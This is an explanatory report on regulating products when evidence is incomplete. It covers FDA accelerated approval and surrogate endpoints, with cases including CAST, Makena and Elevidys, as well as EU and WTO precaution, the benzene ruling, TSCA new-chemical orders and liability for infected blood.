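The company first shows in clinical trials that its drug changes a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size. If the FDA judges that the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, the company may sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial. If that trial shows a benefit, the FDA grants regular approval. If the trial fails to show a benefit, or the company doesn't run it diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval. The FDA approves each use of a drug separately, so a cancer drug can lose approval for one use and stay on sale for others.

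The lower standard applies only to the link between the measure and the outcome, so the company still has to prove that the drug changes the measure. Some surrogates have stronger evidence behind them. The FDA gives blood pressure drugs regular approval, for example, because many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. "Reasonably likely" covers measures without such a record, and the rules don't set a numerical threshold for it.

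### The AIDS drugs

Regulators approved the first AIDS drug, zidovudine, in 1987 without needing a surrogate, after a trial in which 19 patients on placebo died and only one on the drug did. But those patients were already very ill. Counting deaths among healthier people with HIV would have taken years, during which they would have had few other treatments.

In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP organised a protest of more than 1,000 people outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, arguing that people with a fatal disease should be free to take drugs whose value was still uncertain. In 1991 the FDA approved a second HIV drug, didanosine, mainly because it raised the number of CD4 cells, which the virus destroys. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the agency made this approach a formal programme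 in 1992 in response to patients' campaigns.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

Doctors already had a good reason to distrust surrogates. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the main pumping chambers, and those people are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

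The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient one of three drugs and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it reduced the extra beats. According to their *Preliminary report* (1989), it did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. The investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo for the main trial. Everyone who took a drug in the main trial had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

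Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, according to the abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*. The investigators later stopped testing the third drug, moricizine, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

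Extra heartbeats can predict death without causing it. A badly scarred heart may cause both, and a drug that suppresses the beats would then leave the scar untreated. The drug may also kill in a way that a heart monitor does not record. Without a placebo group, doctors would probably have missed the harm, because they expected some of these patients to die suddenly.

CAST shows that a correlation and a plausible explanation are not enough to validate a surrogate, though it does not show that all surrogates fail. A better check is to collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and see whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual cancer surrogates, such as tumour shrinkage, have only a weak to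 moderate relationship of this kind with survival or quality of life.

### How cancer approvals have turned out

Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. Among those that later won regular approval, the original trial typically had 143 patients, and more than two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group. By the rule of three, a harm that none of 143 patients suffered could still affect up to 1 in 48.

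Several groups of researchers have counted outcomes after approval. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes the results of one study in *JAMA*, which followed drugs for at least five years after approval. The figures in the table refer to approved uses, since one drug may have several.

| Study | Approvals covered | Made regular | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
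| *JAMA* study, from AACR | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |

Tibau and colleagues found that the median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Both figures leave out the 34 approvals that were still open, so they understate the usual delay. By August 2025, companies had missed the deadline for 18 of 67 unconfirmed American approvals that rested on trials without a comparison group, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Uses approved on such trials and later withdrawn had stayed on the market for an average of five years.

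Regular approval is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. In Naci and colleagues' study, only 25 of the 51 approvals that became regular had evidence of longer survival. Tibau and colleagues found a survival gain in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Only 35 of the 102 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those 35 found an improvement. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Maestro Database, 2024) reports that 41% of the drugs in the *JAMA* study improved neither survival nor quality of life.

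Some of these drugs may still help. A trial can miss a real difference in survival if patients on the comparison treatment switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. A drug that delays painful symptoms is worth having even if it does not prolong life, though a trial has to measure symptoms to show that delay.

Outside cancer, the FDA has been slow to act when confirmatory trials fail. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identified eight approved uses with a failed confirmatory trial between 1992 and 2018. Three won regular approval because other trials succeeded. Only one lost approval because of the failed trial, more than 11 years after it was first approved.

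### Makena and the cost of a slow withdrawal

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial in 463 women, using early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health. About 37% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The placebo rate was unusually high, which made the drug look better than it might have against a more typical group.

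The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in 2019. The drug improved neither the surrogate nor the outcome. In both groups, about 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks and about 5% of babies died or had serious complications.

That October the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which was not held until October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew it in April 2023, four years after the trial's results and twelve years after approval.

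The manufacturer argued that the second trial had studied the wrong women. Most lived outside the United States, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and their risk of early birth was lower. The trial recruited mostly abroad partly because the drug was already approved in the United States, so American women could get it without joining a trial. But the FDA looked for a higher-risk group in whom Makena worked and did not find one.

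Makena's failure caused no visible emergency, because no doctor could identify a particular baby that the drug should have saved. The company could also keep selling the drug while it argued, which gave it a reason to prolong the argument.

### Elevidys and the response to deaths

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most stop walking by their early teens and die young. Elevidys, a single infusion from the American company Sarepta, carries a gene for a shortened form of the protein. In June 2023 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 because treated boys' muscles made the shortened protein. This was good evidence that the gene had reached the muscle and was active there, but the shortened protein is artificial, so doctors had little experience for judging how much of it a boy needed. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's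 biologics centre, overruled reviewers who had advised against approval.

The confirmatory trial missed its main goal four months later. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys gained 2.6 points in a year and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some secondary measures, such as the time a boy took to stand up, favoured the drug. In June 2024 Marks again overruled his staff, and the FDA used the trial to support full approval for patients who could walk. The agency also extended accelerated approval to those who could not, although the trial had included none of them.

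Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, in March and June 2025. Shipments for patients who cannot walk stopped that June. In November, the FDA required its most serious kind of warning and limited Elevidys to patients aged 4 and older who can walk (BioSpace, *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*). In the spring of 2026, Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported that it had begun a study in which about 25 patients who cannot walk also take a drug that suppresses the immune system. If that drug makes the treatment safer, the company hopes to offer Elevidys to such patients again.

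The company has also released three-year results, in which treated boys' ability to stand up declined 73% more slowly than untreated boys'. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the placebo group received Elevidys after the first year. The treated boys were therefore compared with boys outside the trial, who may have differed in other ways.

The FDA restricted Elevidys within eight months of the first death, far faster than it withdrew Makena. But in 2024 it had responded to a trial that missed its main goal by letting more patients have the drug, including the group in which the deaths later occurred. Deaths have a date and a likely cause, and they put pressure on everyone involved in a way that a disappointing average result does not. Acting quickly also achieves less with a gene therapy, because the gene cannot be removed from a boy's muscles once he is treated,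 whereas a woman taking Makena could skip her next injection.

Two older Sarepta drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, failed a confirmatory trial in November 2025 but remain on sale. The company has nevertheless applied for full approval, citing data from ordinary medical practice and mostly mild side effects. The FDA should decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

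### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, while the Makena dispute was unresolved. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report their progress every six months, and the FDA can penalise those that do not pursue the trial diligently. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter process of written notice, a meeting with the commissioner and public comment. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw approvals "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

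Some evidence supports starting confirmatory trials early. In Tibau and colleagues' study, drugs with a confirmatory trial already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to reach regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start sooner on the drugs they have most faith in, so requiring every company to start early would probably save less time than this difference. The rule also changes nothing for the many companies that were already starting early. Trials were under way at approval for 79% of the drugs that later succeeded.

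The reform gives the FDA powers that it may choose not to use. The agency can also still accept another surrogate measure as confirmation, so a company can finish its trial on time without showing that patients live longer or feel better.

### New routes for rare diseases

If only a few dozen people have a disease, a randomised trial may be impossible both before and after approval. In November 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for such cases. Their example was KJ, a baby whose doctors treated his rare genetic disease with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. Under the proposal, a company could win approval with evidence that its therapy acts on the intended target and that patients improve, according to BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered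 questions*.

The draft guidance that followed in February 2026 was more cautious. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) that the guidance creates no new pathway or standard. The guidance describes how a company can meet the existing standard when its therapy targets the root genetic cause of a severe disease. In some cases, the first trial in people could also be the main evidence for approval. The same month, Makary and Prasad wrote that one good trial with supporting evidence would become the FDA's default even for common diseases.

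The draft does not specify what companies would have to do after approval. This matters more here than under ordinary accelerated approval, because knowledge of the mechanism can mislead, as it did in CAST. A genetic cause is a much better basis for expecting benefit than a correlation with extra heartbeats, but the therapy may still reach too few cells or cause harm elsewhere in the body. If no trial can show whether either happens, regulators will have to learn it from careful follow-up of every patient.

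Makary and Prasad have since left the agency. On 14 October 2026 its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, launched the Rare Disease Framework Initiative to make decisions more consistent and base them on evidence that companies can realistically collect. The FDA is taking comments until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reports that by mid-November the agency had also issued draft guidance on approving individualised gene-editing products and managing them afterwards. These proposals and consultations do not yet create new legal requirements.

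The case for flexibility is strong. Nearly 95% of patients with rare diseases have no approved treatment, Diamantas wrote in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026). An anonymous commenter quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices* argued, much as the AIDS campaigners did, that such patients "are entitled to weigh risks that a regulator might not choose for them". But patients can weigh a risk only if someone can tell them roughly how large it is and how likely the treatment is to help.

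### When early approval is worth the risk

Defenders of accelerated approval usually cite HIV first, though the first surrogate used there, CD4 count, was a poor one. In Concorde, a European trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who started zidovudine immediately had higher CD4 counts than those who waited. After three years, 92% of those who started immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to saquinavir, a new HIV drug, without a larger trial.

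The FDA approved the HIV drug saquinavir in late 1995 and two stronger drugs of the same kind in March 1996, relying on CD4 counts and the amount of virus in the blood. In 1997 a trial of 1,156 patients found that adding one of these, indinavir, to two older drugs cut the share who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%. Waiting for that trial would have delayed indinavir by about a year. American AIDS deaths fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to little more than 20,000 in 1997.

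Early access has also had successes in cancer, including imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. Naci and colleagues estimated the overall effect of early access on people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. Between 2012 and 2020, some 179,000 of them took cancer drugs during the period of early access. They gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. But three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain, 41 produced none, and four appeared to shorten lives. The model may understate the benefit because it assigns no gain where survival data are missing.

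A defender of the scheme can fairly reply that nobody knew in advance which three drugs would succeed. A scheme strict enough never to approve a failure would have delayed those three as well. The share of approvals that fail is therefore a poor measure of whether the scheme works. Better measures are how much the good drugs help and how long the others stay on sale.

On that point, timing works against patients. A good drug soon wins regular approval, after which patients would have had it anyway, while an ineffective one can remain in use for years. Suppose that a share *q* of drugs work, that each year on one of them brings a benefit *b*, and that each year on any other does harm *h*, including side effects and lost chances to try something better. If every drug has the same number of users, early access does more good than harm when

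*q* × *b* × (years until a good drug is confirmed) > (1 − *q*) × *h* × (years until the FDA settles the others).

In Tibau and colleagues' study, the FDA had settled 132 approvals. Of these, 34 had shown a survival gain, after a median of 2.15 years. The other 98 took a median of 3.81 years to settle. If survival is the only benefit that counts, *b* must be about five times *h* for early access to do more good than harm. Settling the 98 in half the time would reduce this to about two and a half, so the result depends heavily on how quickly failures are ended. The calculation is rough, and it undervalues drugs that help in other ways.

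Approving HIV drugs on a surrogate measure made sense in 1996 because patients had few alternatives and the disease advanced fast enough for a trial to show within about a year whether a drug helped. The surrogate was also close to the cause of the illness, since the drugs worked by stopping the virus from multiplying. Approvals for slower diseases need more safeguards. Before approval, the company should enroll most of the patients for its confirmatory trial, which should measure how well or how long patients live. The FDA and the company should also agree beforehand on which result would end sales, much as the Institute of Medicine wanted for blood. Where doctors cannot stop or reverse a treatment, as with Elevidys, the FDA should ask for stronger evidence at the start and extend access only to groups already studied.

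## What does the law require when no test exists?

Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, so a gap in the evidence counts against the company. Most products do not need that kind of licence, so lawmakers have had to decide whether missing evidence counts against the producer when nobody can measure a danger. Some laws let a government restrict a product on incomplete evidence. Others require the government to show first that the risk is significant, and one American statute treats missing data as a reason for restriction on its own. If people are hurt anyway, courts decide whether the producer or the victim bears the cost.

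### The precautionary principle and Pfizer's antibiotic

In EU law, the precautionary principle lets authorities protect people before anyone has established that a risk is real or how serious it is. The leading case concerns the low doses of antibiotics that farmers used to mix into feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in livestock could become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

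The evidence against virginiamycin was incomplete. Denmark had already banned it, fearing that it would make a related group of medicines ineffective, although Danish doctors were not yet using those medicines on patients. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk in Denmark. It thought a full risk assessment would not be possible until there were figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. When Denmark submitted a new experiment on live rats, the committee replied only that the experiment added nothing new.

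Pfizer sued and lost in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the two limits that the Court of First Instance set. Authorities may act without conclusive evidence that a risk exists and without waiting for further research or for the harm to appear. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one that rests on conjecture nobody has checked scientifically. According to the official summary of the Court's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion ruling on another of the four antibiotics, the available data must adequately support the risk, even if they do not fully demonstrate it.

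An authority that wants to rely on the precautionary principle must first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the time allows. It then decides, as a political matter, what level of risk society should accept. It may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear late. It can depart from the experts' advice, but only for reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Any restriction must be no more burdensome than its aim requires. Judges intervene only if the authority made an obvious error, given what it knew or should have known at the time.

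Irreversibility counted heavily against Pfizer because resistance is almost impossible to undo once it has spread. In the companion case, the authorities had not even asked the committee about bacitracin zinc, the antibiotic at issue. The judges accepted that research on other antibiotics of the same class was enough, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

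No numerical threshold separates an incomplete case from a hypothetical one. The evidence on AIDS in January 1983 would clearly have passed, because the CDC had patients whose only apparent exposure was blood. Britain's 1998 precautions against variant CJD would have been harder to justify, because nobody had yet linked a case to a transfusion. Judges will not choose between competing scientists, so an authority that can cite respectable studies will usually win. Segnana defends this by arguing that scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society accepts. The Council had described its ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research, which offered producers some protection, but the EU went on to ban the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

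### Temporary restrictions under trade law

World Trade Organization rules are stricter about evidence, because a government can use a health scare to keep out foreign goods. Article 2.2 of the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health forbids countries to maintain a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence" (WTO, 2021). Article 5.7 makes an exception for cases where the evidence is insufficient.

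According to Lang (2008), the text then allows a government to adopt a provisional measure based on the pertinent information available. The government must also seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. UNCTAD's *Dispute Settlement*, a United Nations training course, treats these as four separate conditions, and a government that fails to meet any one of them loses the exception.

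Japan lost a WTO case in 1999 over a rule meant to keep out a moth. The rule required exporters to prove that fumigation worked on each variety of a fruit, even if they had already proved it for other varieties. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not sought evidence on whether varieties responded differently to fumigation, though this would have been fairly easy to collect, and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time.

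Later rulings established that evidence is "insufficient" when there is too little of it to carry out a proper risk assessment, not merely when scientists disagree. The EU tested this in its long dispute with the United States and Canada over meat from cattle treated with six hormones (the National Agricultural Law Center describes the dispute's history). After losing the first round in 1998, the EU made its ban on five of the hormones provisional and invoked Article 5.7. In 2008 the Appellate Body held that evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient if new research undermines it, but it could not settle whether that had happened with the hormones.

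Article 5.7 requires a government that restricts a suspected hazard to seek the missing evidence, but it places no such duty on a government that leaves the hazard alone. The agreement would not have required British officials to fund the study of hepatitis C screening that they said they needed.

### Benzene and the duty to show a significant risk

American workplace law puts more of the burden on the regulator. Benzene, a solvent also present in petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had little evidence of leukaemia at 10 ppm or below, so it relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

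In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Without this requirement, he reasoned, the agency could impose enormous costs to regulate any of thousands of suspected carcinogens, with very little benefit. The benzene rule would have required about $266 million of new equipment and lowered exposure for 35,000 workers, at roughly $7,600 per worker. In the part of the refining industry that produced benzene, it would have cost $82,000 per worker.

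Stevens said he was not asking OSHA for exact numbers. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes. OSHA could choose its own threshold between the two and did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

The record contained a figure that might have met this test. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000, half the rate in Stevens's petrol example. Many of those workers breathed much less than the 10 ppm limit, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. But OSHA had rejected the estimate as irreconcilable with the evidence and maintained that nobody could calculate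 the number of lives at stake.

The four dissenters in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* saw the lack of direct evidence on low benzene exposures as the central problem. Benzene can take from 2 to more than 20 years to cause leukaemia, and employers had only recently had to reduce exposures to about 10 ppm, so direct evidence on lower exposures would not exist for a long time. Justice Marshall objected that the ruling put "the burden of medical uncertainty" on the workers whom Congress had meant to protect.

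OSHA then did the calculation and reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987, estimating that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. So the Court's requirement could be met, at least for a chemical with decades of exposed workers to study. But the limit came nine years late, and a regulator facing a new hazard may have no such workers to study.

Stevens had also suggested, as a partial answer to that problem, that OSHA could require employers to monitor workers exposed below the limit, and could lower the limit if the results showed it was too high. The agency later did something similar for dust in cottonseed mills. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the government's medical evidence was too limited to show a significant risk, but every medical expert recommended regular checks on workers, partly to find out how large the risk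 was. OSHA dropped the exposure limit and kept the medical checks, which an appeals court upheld in 1987.

### Restricting a chemical because nobody has tested it

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new industrial chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance, but it does not have to test the chemical first. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reported that 67% of these notices contained no test data and 85% contained none on health. Its figures appear to predate 2016, when Congress strengthened the law.

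Section 5 of the Act, as the U.S. Code now gives it, requires the EPA to reach a conclusion about every new chemical:

- If the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the EPA must restrict or ban it.
- If the information is insufficient for "a reasoned evaluation", the EPA must issue an order under section 5(e). It must do the same if the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or if people or the environment will be exposed to large amounts.
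- If the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead.

Before 2016, a company could begin production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. Rawson (1994) explains that to issue a section 5(e) order, the EPA then had to find both that the information was insufficient and that the chemical might be dangerous or would reach many people. Insufficient information is now enough by itself for an order. In an older EPA template order, this finding begins "EPA is unable to determine the potential for" and leaves a blank for the harm.

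An order lets the company make and sell the chemical only under the order's conditions, as the EPA's *TSCA Section 5 Order for a New Chemical Substance* (2024) specifies. These can include protective clothing, limits on releases into water, or a production limit that the company may not exceed until it submits the results of a particular test. If the results are good, the company can ask the EPA to relax the order.

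An order binds only the company that receives it, so the agency usually follows it with a rule that requires any other manufacturer to give 90 days' notice before using the chemical in a way the order would not allow (EPA, *Actions under TSCA Section 5*). These rules cannot require testing, so the Environmental Defense Fund (2017) objected to relying on them in place of orders.

This procedure lets the EPA avoid choosing between a ban and unrestricted sale, but the agency must still set conditions without knowing what the chemical does. It might require gloves, for example, when the danger comes from breathing the chemical. The agency often decides which chemicals need an order based on the known effects of similar ones, which amounts to using a substitute test and can mislead in the same way.

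The EPA has to justify asking for data on chemicals already on the market. Since 2016 the agency has been able to order tests when it needs new information for a risk evaluation, and it has three years to complete an evaluation of a high-priority chemical (D.C. Circuit, 2024). Missing data therefore counts against a new chemical but mostly in favour of an existing one, even though the existing one may already have reached millions of people.

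### Infected blood as a defective product

All these rules apply before harm occurs. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this kind of regulation handles hard-to-quantify harms poorly, and that the lighter versions now common for AI lack the feedback that lawsuits provide. A court hearing a claim for damages has an advantage over a regulator because it knows that someone was hurt, but it must still decide whether a producer should pay for a danger that no test could have found.

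An English judge, Michael Burton, ruled on this question in *A v National Blood Authority* in March 2001. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions after 1 March 1988, when the Consumer Protection Act took effect. The Act implemented a 1985 EU directive that makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. For part of the period in which the claimants were infected, there was no test for the virus, so the blood service could not have known which bags were infected.

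The Blood Authority first argued that the blood was not defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and the Authority thought they could not expect the impossible. Burton disagreed because the public expected clean blood, and nobody had told them what doctors knew, that some of it carried hepatitis. An infected bag also differed from what the service meant to supply. He held that it did not matter whether the service could have avoided the infection, because the directive was meant to spare victims from having to prove fault.

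The Authority then raised the "development risks" defence, which protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Nobody could have discovered the virus in a particular bag, but Burton held that the defence covers only dangers that were still unknown. Once people know that some bags are infected, a producer who keeps supplying blood does so at its own risk. He also found that the service should have been using the substitute tests by March 1988, but his main ruling did not depend on this.

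A court in Amsterdam had reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient had caught HIV from a donor so recently infected that the test could not yet detect it. The judges agreed that the blood was defective but allowed the defence because nobody could have found the virus in that donation. More recent English judges, in cases about artificial hips, have also rejected Burton's view that avoidability never matters. His reading of the defence still suits known hazards better, because under the Amsterdam approach a producer can know that its product will injure some people and owe them nothing as long as it cannot tell which units are defective.

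### American blood shield laws

The Illinois Supreme Court had reasoned much as Burton did in a 1970 case, *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital*. It held a hospital strictly liable for blood infected with hepatitis, even though no test could have detected the infection. The legislature reversed the result within about a year. Nearly every state eventually adopted a "blood shield" law, which classes supplying blood as a service rather than the sale of a product, so patients must prove negligence. Legislators feared that suppliers facing strict liability would raise prices or stop collecting blood.

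The lack of a test also hindered negligence claims over AIDS. A woman in Maryland received infected blood in February 1984 and died in 1992. In *John Doe, et al. v. American National Red Cross*, her family argued that the Red Cross should have tested donors for the hepatitis B core antibody and asked men about their sexual history. Motz (1994) ruled for the Red Cross without a trial because it had done what other blood banks did and what regulators required.

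Following industry practice is not always a complete defence. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, though few tugs had them. The Colorado Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to blood banks in *Quintana v. United Blood Services* (1992), allowing a jury to consider whether all of them had "unduly lagged". Motz accepted that the Doe family might be able to make the same argument but found almost no evidence for it. One of the family's experts had chaired a California task force that declined to recommend substitute tests in September 1983. Stanford had been using a substitute test since July, but it was a different test. Activists had also threatened to encourage men to lie if the Red Cross asked them about sex.

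The ruling fits the law of negligence, but it shows how well that law protects an industry whose members act together. The Red Cross was protected by a practice it had helped set, having joined the other blood banks in January 1983 in advising against both measures. The Institute of Medicine, which favoured both measures but was not deciding liability, suggested that the government consider a no-fault fund to compensate patients.

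### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has replaced its 1985 directive with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the 1987 Act remains in force.

The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a device or supplies it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim compensation, for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of personal data, so a company that loses money because software failed has to rely on other laws.

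The new directive keeps the development risks defence. Under the old directive, countries could drop it, and France did so for products derived from the human body. Countries may keep such exceptions or add new ones for specific kinds of product, if they can show a public interest and notify the European Commission. The wording still does not settle whether the defence covers a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular item, a question on which courts in London and Amsterdam have disagreed.

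The defence is narrower for products that the maker continues to control. A kettle maker is liable for defects that science could have discovered when the kettle went on sale. A software company that keeps sending updates is also liable for defects that became discoverable later, while it still controlled the product. It is liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

Claimants also get help proving their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that injury, such as one in the EU's AI Act. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that it was likely. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, but victims whose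 injuries were slow to appear have up to 25 years.

### What each rule gives a producer reason to find out

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that a $1 million study would clear its chemical. Selling without restrictions is worth $5 million more to the company than selling with them, and the regulator will act on whatever the study finds.

| | Before the study | If the study clears the chemical | If it finds danger | Average gain from the study |
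|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show the risk | Unrestricted | No change | Loses $5 million | −$2 million |
| Missing data justifies restriction | Restricted | Gains $5 million | No change | +$3 million |

When the regulator must show the risk, as with benzene, the study costs the company $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of costing it $5 million more. Under section 5(e), the same study has a four-in-five chance of earning the company $5 million. In the benzene case, a company would do better not to run the study, so the regulator would have to pay for the research or order it. This is why monitoring duties like those in the cottonseed mills are valuable.

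A precautionary ban also gives producers a reason to do research, but a weaker one. The authority has wide freedom to decide what risk is acceptable, so good results do not oblige it to lift the ban. Pfizer could have financed more studies of virginiamycin and still lost its market in 2006.

A blood supplier that must compensate every patient it infects saves money by developing a test, or by using an imperfect one whenever the test costs less than compensating for the infections it prevents. On Harold Gunson's figures for hepatitis C, the discarded donations would probably have cost much less than the damages for chronic liver disease. Under a negligence rule, a supplier is safest doing what its competitors do. Once one blood bank adopts a new test, patients can argue that all the others were negligent not to use it, and perhaps that the first should have started sooner.

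These incentives depend on victims being able to trace the harm. The woman in the Maryland case tested positive more than six years after her transfusion, and the Red Cross learned of the infected donor only because his doctor reported his death. The incentives also depend on producers expecting to lose in court. Strict liability applied to British blood from March 1988, but the blood services did not start screening for hepatitis C until September 1991, and Burton did not rule on what the Act meant for them until ten years later.

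## How should a regulator choose between waiting, restricting and permitting?

Most of the laws described so far leave officials to decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait for better evidence. The simplest way to decide is to compare the average outcome expected from each option.

### The expected cost of waiting

Suppose that a product is either safe or harmful and that a perfect test will be ready in *t* years. Let *p* be the chance that the product is harmful, *h* the total harm it would then do, and *b* the yearly benefit if it is safe. A regulator who waits avoids an expected harm of *p* × *h* but gives up an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*. Waiting is better when

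*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*.

Harm and benefit can be measured in any unit, such as years of healthy life, as long as both use the same one. If the benefit is 10 a year, the wait is six months and the harm is 500, the two sides are equal when *p* is about 1%. This break-even point rises to about 4% for a two-year wait and 9% for a five-year wait.

The formula assumes that a harmful product does all its damage before anyone can stop it. If the regulator would notice the harm early and withdraw the product, *h* is smaller and the case for waiting is weaker.

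An imperfect test can make waiting worse than deploying now, even when waiting for a perfect test would be better. If *p* is 2% and benefits are counted over ten years, deploying now is worth (0.98 × 10 × 10) − (0.02 × 500) = 88, while waiting six months for a perfect test is worth 0.98 × 10 × 9.5 = 93.1. If the test instead has a sensitivity of 60% and gives false alarms for 10% of safe products, and the regulator never allows a flagged product, waiting is worth (0.98 × 0.9 × 95) − (0.02 × 0.4 × 500) = 79.8.

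| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 88.0 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 93.1 |
| Wait for the weak test and never allow a flagged product | 79.8 |
| Wait for the weak test and ignore the result | 83.1 |
| Wait for the weak test and hold flagged products another six months for a perfect one | 88.6 |

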